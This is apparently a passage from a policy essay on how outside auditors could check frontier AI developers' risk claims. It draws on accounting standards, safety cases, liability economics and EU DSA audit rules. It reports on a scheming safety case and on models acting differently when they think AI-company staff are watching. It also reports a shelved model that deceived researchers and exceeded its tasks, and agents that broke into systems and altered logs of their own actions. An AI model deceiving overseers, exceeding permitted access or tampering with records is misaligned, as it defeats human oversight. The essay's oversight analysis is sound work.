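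No evidence available in advance could support a promise that no catastrophe will occur, because the outcome depends on criminals, thieves and other companies that the auditor has never examined. A catastrophe is also possible when every claim of low risk is well founded. Suppose ten developers each show convincingly that their risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A catastrophe would be a good reason to reopen the file, but it would not prove that the auditor was wrong to accept the developer's reasoning.

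### How accountants handle forecasts

Accountants have long faced a version of this problem, because companies that borrow money or sell shares publish forecasts and want an auditor to report on them. The international standard for this work is ISAE 3400, published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

Suppose a hotel company forecasts a profit of €5 million next year, assuming that guests fill 80% of its rooms and energy prices stay level. The auditor can redo the arithmetic and check that the figures are consistent. Under ISAE 3400, the auditor can then give a positive opinion, meaning a direct statement that the company properly prepared the forecast on the basis of its assumptions.

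The assumptions are harder to give assurance on because the evidence for them is partly speculative. The auditor normally gives only "moderate" assurance, roughly what other standards call limited assurance, and words it negatively: "nothing has come to our attention which causes us to believe" that the assumptions are not a reasonable basis for the forecast. ISAE 3400 allows a positive opinion on the assumptions if the auditor finds the evidence strong enough.

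The auditor gives no opinion on whether the hotels will earn €5 million. The report must warn that the actual result is likely to differ from the forecast, perhaps materially.

| Part of the forecast | What the auditor may conclude under ISAE 3400 | Counterpart in a developer's claim of low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Moderate assurance, worded negatively; a positive opinion only if the evidence is strong enough | A model that fails the company's biology tests could not help a novice make a pathogen |
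| Calculation from the assumptions | Positive opinion | If the assumptions hold, the conclusion of low risk follows |
| Outcome | No opinion, and a warning that results will probably differ | No catastrophe will occur |

Auditing standards differ on how much assurance an auditor can give about a forecast's assumptions. Under *AT Section 301*, from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the forecast, but warns that actual results may differ. In Australia, the AUASB's *Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3450* (2022) allows only limited assurance on the assumptions, but allows reasonable assurance on how the company prepared the forecast.

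The US standard also includes a sample report on a forecast with a failed assumption. A company forecasts that its defense contracts will continue at the current level, but the contracts are about to expire, nobody is negotiating new ones, and the government has already hired another supplier. The auditor must give an adverse opinion on the whole forecast. The standard does not allow the auditor to call the forecast sound "except for" the contracts, because readers would find it hard to work out how that exception affects the other figures. Readers would have the same difficulty if an auditor called a claim of low risk sound except for the assumption that nobody can steal the AI model.

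The caution of the international and Australian rules suits frontier AI better than the US approach. An auditor of a hotel's forecast can draw on years of occupancy figures and, as ISAE 3400 suggests, check how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were. Nobody will ever be able to check a developer's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of catastrophe against results in this way. ISAE 3400 is only an analogy here, because it covers financial forecasts and excludes those in general or narrative terms, although the IAASB notes that many of its procedures may suit them. Its advice on timing carries over easily: assumptions become more speculative the further ahead they reach, so a forecast for a new product might cover only a short period, divided into weeks or months.

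The DSA requires auditors to have reasonable assurance for every conclusion, including whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are effective. Applied to frontier AI, that rule would require more confidence in the safeguards against a pathogen than ISAE 3400 normally requires in the assumptions behind a financial forecast.

### Safety cases

An auditor can judge a developer's reasoning only if the developer writes it down in a form that somebody can check. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their frameworks.

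A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Developers of AI safety cases sometimes leave out the arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published example in which evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence establishes that claim.

Google DeepMind has published a fuller case about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it as outside reviewers. In simplified form it runs:

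- **Claim:** Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally.
- **Argument:** to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- **Evidence:** published research and the company's own analysis of threats support the view that a model needs both abilities. Test results support the view that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

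In this form the conclusion follows from the premises, so an auditor could give a positive opinion on that inference, as an accountant does on the arithmetic of a forecast. The assumption open to challenge is that severe harm requires great stealth. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or case studies supporting this, and looked for cases of severe harm without great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

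The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were accidents, so they do not show that a model could get the access it would need to cause similar damage on purpose. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. CrowdStrike's does not, and its update did the damage without stealth because ordinary controls let it through, so that one case is enough to cast doubt on the assumption.

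Barrett and colleagues judged the test results moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the more important claim that it lacks them in actual use. The reviewers also could not tell which uses the case covered, because "internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

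An auditor who found these gaps in a case that a company had relied on should refuse to give even limited assurance on its assumptions. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind relied on this one, since it may have been a research exercise. The reviewers praised the company for publishing it, and the gaps were easier to find because the company had set out its reasoning step by step. A bare statement that the model had passed its safety tests would have given the reviewers much less to criticize.

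Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that developers tend to write safety cases at the end, to justify releasing a model they have already built. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. An auditor could therefore ask what the developer changed during training because of a risk it had identified. If the developer changed nothing, it may have written the case to defend a decision it had already made.

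### How much the auditor takes on trust

A well-reasoned argument doesn't support its conclusion if the facts in it are false, and the company supplies most of those facts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thoroughly an auditor has checked them.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? (as of January 2026) |
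|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the parts sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
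| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Very little, mainly that nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, reads internal records and interviews staff, but could still miss a secret training run. AAL-3 would require access to everything, along with computing records detailed enough to reveal a large hidden training run. AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, would include unannounced inspections and hardware tests. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption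 that large investments would begin soon.

A review by three METR researchers shows how much an auditor may have to take on trust. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That access should allow work closer to AAL-2.

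An auditor who wants reasonable assurance that a developer followed its framework probably needs at least AAL-2, because at AAL-1 the auditor would mostly be repeating what the company said. Higher levels help much less in judging whether the framework's reasoning is sound. They guard against deception and looking in too few places, but an honest company can still be wrong. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even at AAL-3 an auditor could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. The levels also do not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

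### When readers take the opinion for a certificate of safety

An auditor may sign a careful statement about compliance, and the company may then advertise that its models are "independently audited". Most people will never read the report, and many will assume that the auditor found the models safe.

Accountants have some protection against this. ISAE 3400 requires the warning about the outcome to appear in the report itself, and the auditor must turn down the work if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic or the forecast does not suit its intended use. Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance work, criteria designed for one particular audit are unsuitable if they would make the report misleading. An auditor could use that rule against a framework that commits a developer only to "appropriate" safeguards, since almost any conduct would comply with it. US rules go further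 for "what-if" projections. Companies may show these with the auditor's name only to parties who are negotiating with them directly, such as a bank, and who can ask questions, whereas the public has no such chance to question a developer.

None of this helps people who see only the advertisement. Separate conclusions on compliance and reasoning would at least make it harder to present one as the other. The two can differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single pass or fail would have left out one of those findings.

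### When nobody knows enough to judge the reasoning

Auditors may also be unable to judge a developer's reasoning. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Some problems are too hard for developers as well. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who they believe the user is, and tend to answer more cautiously when they think the user works for an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning but newer ones do not, and that the field does not really know how to solve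 the problem.

Still, an auditor can judge whether an argument supports a claim about risk without knowing the true risk. If neither the company nor anyone else can tell whether a model behaves differently with the company's own staff, the auditor can conclude that any claim of very low risk depending on the answer goes beyond the evidence. Finding fault is also easier than giving approval, which requires every step of the argument to hold. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case needed only about four person-months and had little contact with the company.

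The objection is much stronger against a favorable verdict. Limited assurance is the more honest form for such a verdict, but an auditor can easily sign "nothing has come to our attention" after examining very little, so the report should describe how much the auditor examined. The auditor also has to choose the level of assurance at the start. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance just because the evidence was insufficient.

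Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that outside evaluators should instead publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. Readers would need to see the evidence to judge whether METR weighed it sensibly, whereas they can understand a finding that a company released a model before finishing its tests without seeing the test results.

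## Irreversible harm and the timing of an audit

An audit can be correct but come too late to help anyone. Platform regulators can accept a report on a past period because most platform harm builds up gradually. Suppose a fault in a video app exposes 1,000 more teenagers to self-harm videos every month. The auditor finds the fault after a year, and the company repairs it three months later. By then 15,000 teenagers have seen the videos, and some may be permanently harmed. But if the fault would otherwise have lasted three years, the audit still protects 21,000 others.

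A model that helps someone release a pathogen does nearly all its harm through one event. An audit the following year could improve the developer's later models but could not undo that event. The audit has to happen before the harm, which may occur well after the model's release, since a dangerous model could be on sale for a year before anyone misuses it.

### Making companies pay or setting rules

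Economists have long studied a similar choice, in which a government can either let a company decide how careful to be and make it pay for any harm, or set safety rules in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that bear on the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

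For frontier AI, some of these considerations favor liability and others favor regulation. A developer knows more about its models than any official does, which favors liability, because officials cannot base a general rule on knowledge that only the company has. Liability is probably also less expensive to run, since courts act only after something goes wrong. But the victims of an attack may never learn that a model contributed to it, and a large enough catastrophe would cause losses greater than any developer's assets.

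*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 exactly like one that would cost $30,000, because they can lose no more than $30,000 either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A $100 million precaution that halved that chance would reduce the expected damage by $500 million, so it would be well worth taking. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million, and a developer that cared only about money would skip it. The same developer could pay in full for a cyberattack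 that did $2 billion of damage, so liability works much better for the smallest harms that meet the legal definition of catastrophic risk than for the largest.

Shavell considers two remedies that might help, a negligence rule and insurance. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. This strengthens the incentive, but not enough in the example, where the developer would have to spend $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. A court would also have to know what proper care was, and no settled standard exists for frontier models. With insurance, a person who has $30,000 and insures fully against a $100,000 loss spends seven-tenths of the premium on damage that the victims would otherwise have borne, and so may prefer not to insure. Insurance can also make a company less careful if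 the insurer cannot observe its precautions, and an auditor's report could help by giving the insurer that information.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally best. A regulator who cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability then pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. The exception is when a company has so little money compared with the harm, or is so unlikely to face a lawsuit, that liability has no effect beyond the standard. A pandemic would probably fall under that exception, so rules and timely checks on whether companies follow them matter most for the worst events.

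Rules made in advance can also encourage useful activity. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that because courts make mistakes, fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from doing things that benefit society. In some situations, it argues, a company that meets safety standards should face lower penalties or no liability. This reasoning applies when society gains more from the activity than the company does. A developer that would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe may instead gain more from the activity than society does. Illinois's audit law does not reduce liability in this way, and it leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place. The law's own penalties, at most $3 million for a repeat violation, would add almost nothing to the cost of a disaster.

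### Choices that nobody can undo

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave an economic reason for caution when a decision is final. They considered whether to develop land when development cannot be undone and people might later learn more about the value of preserving the land.

Suppose a dam would bring benefits of 100, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 20 or 160. The valley is worth 90 on average, so building now gains 10. If a year's study would reveal the valley's true value and the delay would cost 5, the government could wait and build only if the valley turned out to be worth 20. That gains 80 half of the time, which is 40 on average, or 35 after the cost of delay. Waiting is therefore much better, even though building now looks worthwhile. If engineers could remove the dam for free and restore the valley,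 the government could build at once and correct any mistake later.

The extra value of waiting comes from what the developer learns in the meantime, so postponing a release for a month without testing the model achieves little. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Deaths from a pathogen would be permanent in either case. Waiting can also do permanent damage if the model would have prevented some other harm during the delay.

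### An illustration of checking first

The figures in this illustration are hypothetical. A new model has a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, meaning one that will cause a catastrophe costing 10,000 units. Without a check, the expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units. An outside check before release catches 80% of such flaws, and the developer repairs every flaw that the check finds. The delay costs 2 units. The expected saving is

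0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 8 units

Checking first therefore gives a net gain of 6 units. The same check after the catastrophe would prevent none of the loss. The gain is smaller if the flaw is less likely or the check is less effective.

| Chance of a fatal flaw | Flaws caught | Expected saving | Cost of delay | Net gain from checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.02% | 80% | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
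| 0.1% | 15% | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.05% | 40% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the check catches 80% of fatal flaws, it is worth doing only when the chance of such a flaw is above 0.025% (1 in 4,000). If the chance of a flaw is 0.1%, the check must catch more than 20% of flaws to be worth doing. Nobody can estimate a real model's chance of a fatal flaw precisely enough to know whether it is above 1 in 4,000, and a few years without a disaster would not help. The calculation therefore cannot settle the argument, but it does clarify what people disagree about.

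The catch rate is somewhat easier to study, because testers could plant known flaws in a practice model and count how many the check finds. For an outside check, the rate that matters is the share it catches of the flaws the developer's own tests missed. An auditor who only repeats the developer's tests might catch almost none of these.

The illustration also understates the value of later checks, because it assumes that the catastrophe has already happened. Suppose that the flaw is equally likely to cause the catastrophe at any time in the year after release, and that the developer can withdraw the model immediately. A check that finished three months after release would save three-quarters of the 8 units. That is 6 units with no loss from delay, which is as good as checking first. A check that finished after nine months would save 2. A quick review after release could therefore be a reasonable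 substitute for some models. It would be a poor substitute if attackers tried a new model in its first week, and nearly useless for a model that anyone can download.

### A yearly audit of models that change every few months

The yearly audit duty in Illinois begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the duties to file a disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers start a year earlier, but the framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor hired in January 2028 would therefore have no past compliance with the framework duty to examine. The act published by the Illinois General Assembly also sets no deadline for the auditor's report. It requires only that the company publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

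Suppose an auditor examines the whole of 2028 and reports on 1 March 2029. If the developer released new models on the first of February, May, August and November, the report would arrive 13, 10, 7 and 4 months after the releases. The developer might have replaced the first three models by then. This pace is not unusual. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 alone, with another model planned for October. Companies also often use new models internally before releasing them, so the delay between a model's first use and the report would be even longer.

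Illinois does require some information earlier. Before or at release, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. For models it uses internally, it must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The developer writes these summaries itself and can release a model before an auditor has reviewed them.

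The yearly audit could still be useful. If the auditor discovers that managers regularly overrule the safety team, that finding is likely to apply to the next model too, and it may come before any harm has occurred. But a finding about how well a particular model refuses dangerous requests could be out of date before the auditor signs the report.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, to the software around it or to the way people use it can make a correct audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose deep reviews at intervals for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would run continuously on things that change fast, such as the behavior of a model's API.

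Each finding would also come with validity conditions, which are the assumptions it rests on, and would lapse automatically if one of them failed. Suppose an auditor finds that a model's safeguards keep people without biology training from getting useful help with a pathogen. The finding might hold only as long as:

- the developer does not train the model further;
- the program that screens requests stays on for every customer;
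- nobody publishes a trick that reliably gets past the model's refusals;
- nobody steals the model's weights.

If the developer trained the model further in March, the finding would lapse that day, and customers and regulators would know that no current conclusion existed until somebody reviewed the change. Software could monitor the first two conditions by comparing the running model with the audited one and checking the screening program's settings. People would have to watch for new tricks. A theft might go unnoticed for months, while the finding still appeared valid.

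Validity conditions fit AI better than an opinion that nominally covers a whole year, but their value depends on who decides whether a condition has failed. If a review began only when the company considered an incident serious, the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have led to one, because OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test. A condition agreed in advance, such as no agent reaching the open internet from a closed test, would have left the staff much less discretion.

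Reviewing every release takes time as well as money. At the prices that Brundage and colleagues give for their most basic level, five audits a year would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, at most 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the Illinois duty. A company that releases three models in one month could afford the fees, but waiting weeks or months for each audit would slow it down. To avoid that delay, reviewers would have to concentrate on what had changed since the last deep review. That is risky with AI models, because further training for one purpose, such as better coding, can change how a model behaves in other areas.

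A lapsed finding also doesn't take a model out of use. Somebody would need the power to do that.

### The release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned an October release and that its own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Gangwar writes that the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive the researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and that improvement makes such faults more dangerous.

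The decision is good evidence that a check before release can work. The testers found the faults while the company could still keep the model from the public, and OpenAI was willing to withdraw an important product weeks before its launch. The withdrawal weakens the claim that competition makes stopping impossible.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model that failed its tests is weak evidence that companies can be left to check themselves. OpenAI ran the tests, set the pass mark and decided what to release, so outsiders learned of one failure but could not judge how close the released models had come to failing. A company also has more reason to stop a release over faults that annoy customers, such as ignoring instructions, than to stop a reliable product that would give slightly too much help to someone planning a poisoning.

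An auditor arriving a year later could still compare GPT-6.1 Astra's test results with those of the models OpenAI did release, to check whether the company applied the same standard each time. If a released model had scored just as badly on a test that blocked GPT-6.1 Astra's release, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated the two differently.

### Arguments against checking before release

Delay is the most obvious drawback of an outside check. If five models a year each waited for one, and each delay lost 2 units of value, the total loss would be 10 units. If a single model accounted for nearly all of the year's risk, checking only that one would reduce risk almost as much and lose only 2 units. A rule that made every minor update wait would therefore be hard to defend. But somebody has to identify the riskiest model, and the developer has an interest in describing a large improvement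 as a small one. A fair compromise would be to run short capability tests on every model and a longer check on any that scored much higher than its predecessor.

There may also be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues count growing the auditing profession quickly, without losing quality, among the most urgent challenges. If ten developers each released five models a year, and each check took one team two months, the checks would occupy more than eight teams all year, even if the releases were evenly spaced. A shortage would leave finished models waiting and put pressure on auditors to pass them quickly. Voluntary checks would not create the same queue, but developers could skip them when they were most needed.

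Some delays also reduce safety, because a model that is very good at finding flaws in software helps the people who repair them. If the model in the illustration would have prevented 7 units of damage during the delay, the total loss from waiting would be 9 units, more than the 8 that the check saves. The strength of this objection depends on what defenders already have. When models appear every few months, a short delay may leave defenders with a model only slightly worse than the new one. A developer could also give trusted defenders early access, although each extra user adds to the risk that the model is misused or stolen.

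The hardest objection is that a check before release can come too late. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release. A thief could copy a model's weights as soon as training ended, or even earlier. Calling off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers but did not in itself remove it from OpenAI's computers.

The obvious response is to audit a model earlier, before the developer uses it extensively inside the company. From 2028 the Illinois act will require a developer's framework to describe the developer's own review at that point, but the act does not require an outsider to take part. Outside evaluators already working inside the company could take part without much delay. They would have less evidence than an auditor at release, because nobody would yet have used the model for real work, and the developer would probably keep changing it. An early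 finding would therefore need more validity conditions and would lapse sooner.

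## Audit features that carry over

An audit done early enough to prevent a disaster can still be worthless if the company withholds important records or the auditor fears losing a client. The DSA has rules to address both problems. Whether a DSA rule would also work for frontier AI depends on its purpose. Checking a sample of complaints is useful only if harm leads people to complain, but a ban on bonuses for favorable audit opinions makes sense even when no one can see the harm.

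### The limits on auditors

Under Article 37 of the DSA, an auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must commit not to sell any in the year after. The same firm may audit a company for at most ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. An auditor who hopes for a consulting contract or has worked with the same managers for fifteen years has a reason to be lenient. Those reasons apply whether or not harm is visible, so the limits carry over to audits of frontier AI.

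The limit on auditors providing other services to the company they audit would be the hardest to apply. In the preamble to the Delegated Regulation, the European Commission includes even one-off tests of a platform's content moderation among the services that can disqualify an auditor, if the company bought them to check its own compliance. The AI equivalent is a test in which a developer pays specialists to attack a model's safeguards, and many of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer have done such work.

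In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organizations assess it from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research studies scheming and had already tested OpenAI's methods of training models not to scheme, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire analyzes what happens inside models, and OpenAI's own researchers will use its findings to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

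A strict version of the DSA rule might stop both Goodfire and Apollo Research from auditing OpenAI for a year. That seems right for Goodfire, since an auditor should not judge safeguards it helped to improve. Excluding Apollo Research would be a greater loss, because few others know as much about scheming. A narrower rule could bar auditors only from judging work they contributed to, and require another firm to audit that work.

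### Access and written answers

The duty to give auditors access to data, staff and premises exists because a company knows things that outsiders cannot find out. This reason is stronger for frontier AI, because an auditor shut out of a frontier developer could test only the models on sale, whereas one shut out of a platform could still open test accounts and interview users.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every use. The Delegated Regulation would let an auditor examine these procedures. Its access duty also extends to subcontractors, which for a frontier developer might include the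 cloud company whose computers run the model.

Developers have already opened some of this to outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. But they did so voluntarily, and a company can refuse. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

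Wider access creates a security risk, because the auditor becomes a target too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor who held a model's weights, or a list of working tricks against its safeguards, would attract more determined attackers. Working at the developer's premises on the developer's machines would be safer, and the DSA's access rules already make this possible.

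The DSA's requirement of a separate written conclusion on each obligation also carries over. It prevents a good record on one duty from hiding a failure on another, which is useful whether or not the failure has hurt anyone. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI has a similar structure. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that it will assess:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control;
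- strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behavior;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo Research might find no attempts at subversion in the records, but also find that the monitoring would have missed some. A reader given only an overall verdict would not learn that the clean record meant little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around claims of this kind, and says many of its principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

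Two other DSA rules carry over. An auditor must explain why if it cannot reach a conclusion, and it must attach its contract to the report. Readers can see from the contract whether the company restricted the auditor's work, which they could not infer from the findings.

The duty to answer recommendations in writing creates a record of what the company knew and what it decided to do. Albert reports that X, in its first answer, refused to implement the recommendations on systemic risk from its auditor, FTI. X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Albert considers this a weak excuse. The duty did not make X change anything, but it exposed X's reasons to criticism.

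Suppose an auditor recommends stopping any hacking test in which an agent reaches the open internet, and the developer refuses because it expects too many false alarms. A year later, the next auditor can check how many false alarms the rule would have caused. If a disaster happens first, a court will have proof that the developer knew about the weakness. This gives managers a reason to take the recommendation seriously before a disaster happens.

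### The compliance function and the files

Article 41 of the DSA requires a compliance function separate from the company's operational teams. Its head reports directly to the board, can warn it about risks, and cannot be removed without its approval. The auditor must evaluate how the compliance officers did their work and how the board took part in risk decisions. These rules are meant to give people other than those who want to launch a product a say in whether it is safe.

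This arrangement might have helped OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when staff who had traced an alert to a hacking test advised that the test could continue. A compliance officer would have had less interest in finishing the test and could have taken the alert to the board. The officer might still have agreed with the staff, especially without the technical knowledge to challenge them. But an auditor could have checked whether anyone senior saw the alert and what they did about it.

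The duty to keep records also carries over, because records let a later reader reconstruct what a company knew. The DSA's minimum of three years suits harms that appear soon after the decision that caused them. Under that minimum, if a developer assessed a model in 2027 and a criminal used a stolen copy in 2032, the developer could have destroyed the assessment in 2030. A better rule would make the developer keep the assessment for as long as anyone might be using the model, and for some years afterwards. California's AI act sets a partial precedent by requiring a developer that redacts a document published under the act to keep the unredacted information for five years.

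The files also need protection from the models. In the Hugging Face incident, agents altered records of their own actions. Developers should therefore store at least one copy of the logs where no agent can change it.

### Why independence has to be stricter

Auditors also have a commercial reason to be honest. If a company collapses a month after its auditor approved the accounts, other companies may not want that auditor to approve theirs. The DSA's limits on auditors make sense even without visible harm, but this commercial incentive works only if bad opinions come to light.

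If ten developers each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in ten years is 9.5%, as calculated earlier. An auditor who wrongly passed all ten every year would have given bad opinions for 100 client-years, with about a 90% chance that no catastrophe had exposed them. Exposure would become more likely than not only after almost 700 client-years. By contrast, if journalists or regulators expose a platform auditor's bad opinions once in every five client-years on average, the chance of at least one exposure after only ten client-years is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

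The auditor's financial incentives are just as lopsided. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict opinion brings a 30% chance of losing a client worth $1 million, an expected cost of $300,000. If being exposed for a lenient opinion would destroy a business worth $50 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure has an expected cost of only $50,000. An auditor that cared only about money would pass the client. Many auditors care about more than money, but an audit system should not depend on that.

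Whistleblowers and near misses can expose a bad audit opinion, as a catastrophe can, but nobody can count on them. Deliberate checking would be more reliable. If a regulator repeated one audit in twenty and recognized half of the bad opinions it examined, the yearly chance of exposure would rise to 2.5%. Over 100 client-years, that gives a 92% chance of at least one exposure, and the auditor's expected loss rises to $1.25 million a year, about four times the cost of being strict. Financial auditors already face regulators who can punish poor work directly. Albert mentions that the UK regulator fined the accounting firm BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence, in a case unrelated to platforms. The DSA creates no body that routinely inspects its auditors' work.

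BDO also replaced the more critical FTI as X's auditor for the second round of DSA audits. According to Albert, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors among the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports. BDO reached no conclusion on matters under investigation, and it belonged to the industry group that had advised auditors to hold back on them.

X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, such as price, and the DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor. But X could easily have predicted what BDO would do, and every other audit firm could see that the firm that had criticized its client most sharply on systemic risk had lost the work. This happened at a social network whose problems are visible to millions of people. The pressure on auditors would be at least as strong at a frontier developer, where outsiders would have much more trouble telling whether the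 dismissed auditor had been right.

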